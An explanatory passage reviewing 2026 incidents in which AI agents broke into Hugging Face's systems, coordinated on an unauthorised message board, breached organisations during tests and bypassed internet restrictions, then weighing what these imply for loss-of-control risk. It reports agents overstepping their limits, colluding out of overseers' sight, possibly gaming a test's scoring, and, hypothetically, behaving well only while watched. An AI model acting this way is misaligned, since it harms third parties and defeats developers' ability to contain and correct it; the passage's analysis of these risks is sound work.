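Part of the anticipated problem arrived in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the testing organisation METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI realised about a week after the attack began that its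 own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

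These incidents show that capable agents can pursue an ordinary goal by means their developers never authorised, and that the barriers around them can fail. Loss of control is therefore no longer pure speculation. But the agents were not superintelligent, people regained control, and some of the failures began with human mistakes in setting up the tests. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, which makes it poor evidence that AI systems want power. However, a system doesn't have to want power to do serious damage.

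How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on how surprising they were. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If such incidents were 90% likely in that case and 30% likely otherwise, the estimate should rise to 25%. If the 30% were instead 80%, because new software often fails in unexpected ways, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents with any new technology, so they can reasonably choose a figure near 80%.

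The incidents also fit Mazarr's prediction that the main danger would be a series of separate harms rather than one sudden leap. Jackson, a RAND researcher, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that if damaging incidents become common, the countries that gain most from AI will be those that can limit the damage. Isolating agents better and reporting incidents promptly to outsiders would help with the kinds of failures that have already occurred, so the case for these measures doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

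Kokotajlo warns that visible failures may be a poor guide to the worst ones. An agent that understood its situation well enough might behave well in every test and misbehave only once nobody could stop it. If he is right, a year without incidents could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that their systems had become better at hiding it.
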